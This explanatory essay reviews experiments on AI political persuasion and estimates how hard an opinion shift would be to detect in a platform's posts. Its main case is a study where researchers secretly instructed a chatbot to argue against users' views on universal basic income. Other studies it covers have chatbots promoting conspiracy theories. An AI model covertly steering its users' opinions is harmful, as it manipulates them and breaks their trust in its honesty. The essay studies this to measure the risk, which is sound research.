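Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could shift its users' opinions by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants used the service for about four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

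- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people kept the unmodified chatbot.
- 632 people kept the unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. Supporters of basic income got arguments against it, and opponents got arguments for it. The eight weeks fell in August and September 2026, during the midterm election campaign, but all three groups experienced the same campaign.

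These are the shifts towards the side that the chatbot argued:

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations of attitude | 0.034 (95% interval about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden effect was building up. The weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant.

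The effect was small partly because the topic seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and some suggested economic questions to the service for all three groups. Even so, only 60 percent of the treated group had encountered the topic by the end, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

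To estimate the effect on the people the arguments reached, the researchers could not simply compare them with everyone else, because people who ask about jobs and money may differ from people who don't. They instead used the random assignment as an instrument. It raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60 percent partly because some mentions of basic income did not take the assigned side.) The effect on those people was therefore about

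0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity is not the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as people with few, but their views moved no further. The arguments were also short, as the sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

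Fading may be another reason. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those who had one within a week, it was 0.059. The researchers warn against reading these figures causally, because participants' own behaviour determined who was in each group. But the effect also faded in their pilot experiment on a different topic. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which defended it to some and gave others a balanced view. The difference between the two groups was 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks.

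Velez and colleagues planned a second survey on basic income four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the effect of the hidden persuasion lasted.

A company could try to get a larger effect by arguing more often or more forcefully, but its users would probably notice. Even with the restrained instruction, treated participants were 0.13 standard deviations more likely than the control group to say the service was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

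### Larger effects in survey experiments

In a typical survey experiment, researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, then immediately ask for their views. The experiment with an open conversation about basic income was of this kind, and its effect was similar to the effects in earlier ones.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two such experiments, with 19,145 people in total, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the first, one conversation with a language model raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a conversation shifted views by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a campaign advertisement.

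*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. Leading models shifted agreement by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. For one of them, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

A later experiment with a much longer follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI shifted attitudes by about 14 points, and the debaters by about 8. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The basic-income experiment's shift of 0.05 on a five-point scale is about 1.2 percent of the scale's range, so an open conversation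 may have roughly as much effect after several months as the hidden persuasion had initially.

The same study suggests why a passing mention has so little effect. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to human length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. A chatbot limited to a sentence or two about basic income can make only a few claims.

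Effects on candidate choice seem to be smaller. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was still about four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier tests. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

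In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They considered the AI more convincing than the human, but donations did not differ between the three groups. In the experiment with canvassers, by contrast, the AI raised the average donation by 21p out of the £1 available. The results may differ because that AI had instructions to raise money for one charity, whereas Cheung's AI gave advice.

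### Which experiments are closer to ordinary use

Survey experiments find large effects because they guarantee that a persuasive conversation happens, which makes them a doubtful guide to ordinary use. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters targeted by one campaign's text-message chatbot in the 2026 midterms replied. Even if a reply led to a 20-point shift in support, as in the immigration experiment, average support among all targeted voters would rise by only about a third of a point.

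The cost of reaching people also reduces AI's advantage over ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including this cost, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

Survey experiments could also understate AI's influence, because they usually test one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who has trusted the same chatbot for years and consults it daily might be easier to persuade. The basic-income experiment tested repeated use and found little effect, but its participants had used the service for only about four weeks before the persuasion started.

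Some aspects of that experiment probably made its effect larger than it would be in practice. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have firm views, paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and added features that steered people towards economics. Other aspects probably made the effect smaller. The instruction was deliberately mild, participants knew they might encounter persuasive material, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade.

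Long exposure to more prominent arguments in daily life can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment that encouraged young adults to follow particular video creators during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants who got quiz incentives to follow progressive-minded creators moved left on policy. Followers of a creator watch whole videos on a subject, whereas users of the hidden-persuasion chatbot saw a sentence or two in an answer about something else.

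For a chatbot that people use for their own purposes, the estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is therefore a better starting point than 0.36. A chatbot whose users often ask it about politics could have an effect between the two. Neither figure includes the effect of AI tools that write people's posts.

### What a platform series could detect

Suppose that 30 percent of a platform's posters use a chatbot that shifts their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, all in the same direction. The share is plausible for chatbots in general. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites a Pew survey from 2026 in which half of US adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily. The average opinion of all posters then moves by

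0.3 × 0.034 ≈ 0.01 standard deviations

An analyst compares the average score of posts before and after the launch. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift at the 5 percent significance level, the number of days needed on each side is

days = 2 × 7.85 / (posts per day × shift²)

At 1,000 posts a day, this is about 150 days before the launch and 150 after it, or 300,000 posts in total. If the chatbot instead had the same effect as the open conversation, the average would move by 0.11 standard deviations, and two days on each side would be enough.

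This calculation assumes that:

- the posts are independent of each other, and the mix of posters stays the same
- the full effect arrives on launch day and does not fade
- no other event changes opinion during the period
- a shift in survey attitudes produces an equal shift in posts, both measured in standard deviations.

A real series would violate all of these. Start with the independence of posts. With 1,000 posts a day, chance alone gives the daily average a standard deviation of about 0.03. Suppose that a shared mood, such as a reaction to the news, adds variation of the same size:

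| Shared mood | Days needed on each side for the small effect |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| Unrelated from day to day | 300 |
| Half carries over to the next day | 600 |
| 90 percent carries over to the next day | 3,000 (more than eight years) |

The large effect would still take no more than four days in any of these cases, but only if every chatbot user had the persuasive conversation at about the same time.

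Collecting more posts reduces only the chance variation. With 10,000 posts a day instead of 1,000, the requirement in the top row falls from 150 days to 15. In the bottom row it falls only from about 3,000 days to 2,900, because the mood that posts share on a given day affects all of them, however many are collected.

Slow drift in opinion can also look like an effect of the chatbot. If opinion was already moving by 0.025 standard deviations a year for unrelated reasons, the averages for the two 150-day periods would differ by 0.01 even if the chatbot had no effect. The analyst can add a straight trend line to the model, but estimating the trend quadruples the number of days needed, to about 600 on each side, even without a shared mood, and the trend has to stay straight for that whole period of more than three years.

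A composition effect could also be as large as the chatbot's effect. If two groups' averages differ by one standard deviation, a change of one percentage point in the mix of the groups would be enough.

The assumption that the chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction also matters. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. Opponents of basic income moved towards it by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters moved away from it by 0.022, although this difference may be due to chance. There were 855 supporters and 468 opponents, so the overall average moved only about 0.006 towards basic income. If 30 percent of posters used such a chatbot, the platform average would move by about 0.002, and detecting that would take more than ten years of data on each side, even in ideal conditions. If a company instead pushed everyone the same way,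 many users would already agree with the chatbot, and the experiment did not test how much a chatbot's agreement strengthens an existing view.

By comparison, with only 2,566 people, the experiment estimated an effect of 0.034 with a standard error of 0.018. It compared people who had the hidden instruction with people who did not, so non-users did not dilute the effect. The researchers also knew each participant's earlier views, which roughly halved the standard error. An analyst who followed the same accounts over time could get some of that reduction, but would still need a comparison group.

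These figures also limit what we can conclude when no effect is visible. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion did little in the 2026 midterms, because Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against an enormous effect. But a one-point shift towards the Republicans could have gone unnoticed, because it might only have reduced the polling error from five points to four.

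### When posts and attitudes move differently

The assumption that posts move as much as attitudes is the hardest to defend. The ideal comparison would need 600 days on each side if posts moved half as much as attitudes, and 38 days if they moved twice as much.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both attitudes and behaviour. Conversations with AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was only 0.05. This estimate is rough because there were so few versions, but it gives no support to predicting behaviour from survey answers.

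Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among existing supporters. If posting works like signing petitions, a chatbot could move a sentiment series without changing anyone's mind. Suppose supporters and opponents of a policy each write half of the posts, and supporters score one standard deviation above the average and opponents one below. If a chatbot leads supporters to post 5 percent more, the average rises by 0.024 standard deviations, more than twice the shift from hidden persuasion.

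*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and participants then wrote mock social media posts. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially. Arguing against the theory also had a large effect on the posts, but arguing for it had little. People may hesitate to endorse a conspiracy theory in public even after they start to believe it. If so, a time series of posts would show persuasion against the theory but miss persuasion in favor of it.

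Researchers could give a random half of volunteers access to a chatbot, survey all the volunteers, and collect their real posts with permission. They could then measure how the volunteers' attitudes relate to what they post.

### Checking a claim that is too large

Experiments can still be useful when a platform series cannot detect the expected effect, because they show when a reported effect is implausibly large. The check is to divide the reported shift by the share of posters who used the AI system:

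implied effect per user = shift in the average / share of posters who used the system

Suppose an analyst reports that a chatbot launch moved average opinion on a forum by 0.2 standard deviations, and 30 percent of posters used the chatbot. The implied effect per user is 0.67 standard deviations, nearly twice that of an openly persuasive conversation and about 20 times that of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. An election or a change in who posts would more likely explain the shift.

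The analyst could reply that the chatbot had an effect the experiments did not measure. Opinions may have spread from users to other people, but the spread would have to multiply the effect of hidden persuasion about twentyfold. Or the chatbot may have changed the wording of posts. If it edited 5 percent of them, the scores of the edited posts would have to shift by an average of four standard deviations. Researchers can test these explanations separately. For example, they can test the effect of wording by running a sample of old posts through the same chatbot and scoring them again.

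The check works only if the effects are in comparable units. The actual shift in slant on Reddit was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and persuasion experiments alone cannot rule out a shift that small. If slant were normally distributed, the change in rank that Wang and colleagues reported would mean a shift of about half a standard deviation, which is more than the open conversation produced.

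The upper ends of the confidence intervals give rough limits. If 30 percent of posters used the chatbot, hidden persuasion of the kind tested would move the average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. If every one of those users had an openly persuasive conversation, the limit would be about 0.12. An analyst who finds a shift of 0.06 after a launch, and has no reason to think the chatbot argued openly, should attribute at least two-thirds of it to something other than this kind of hidden persuasion.
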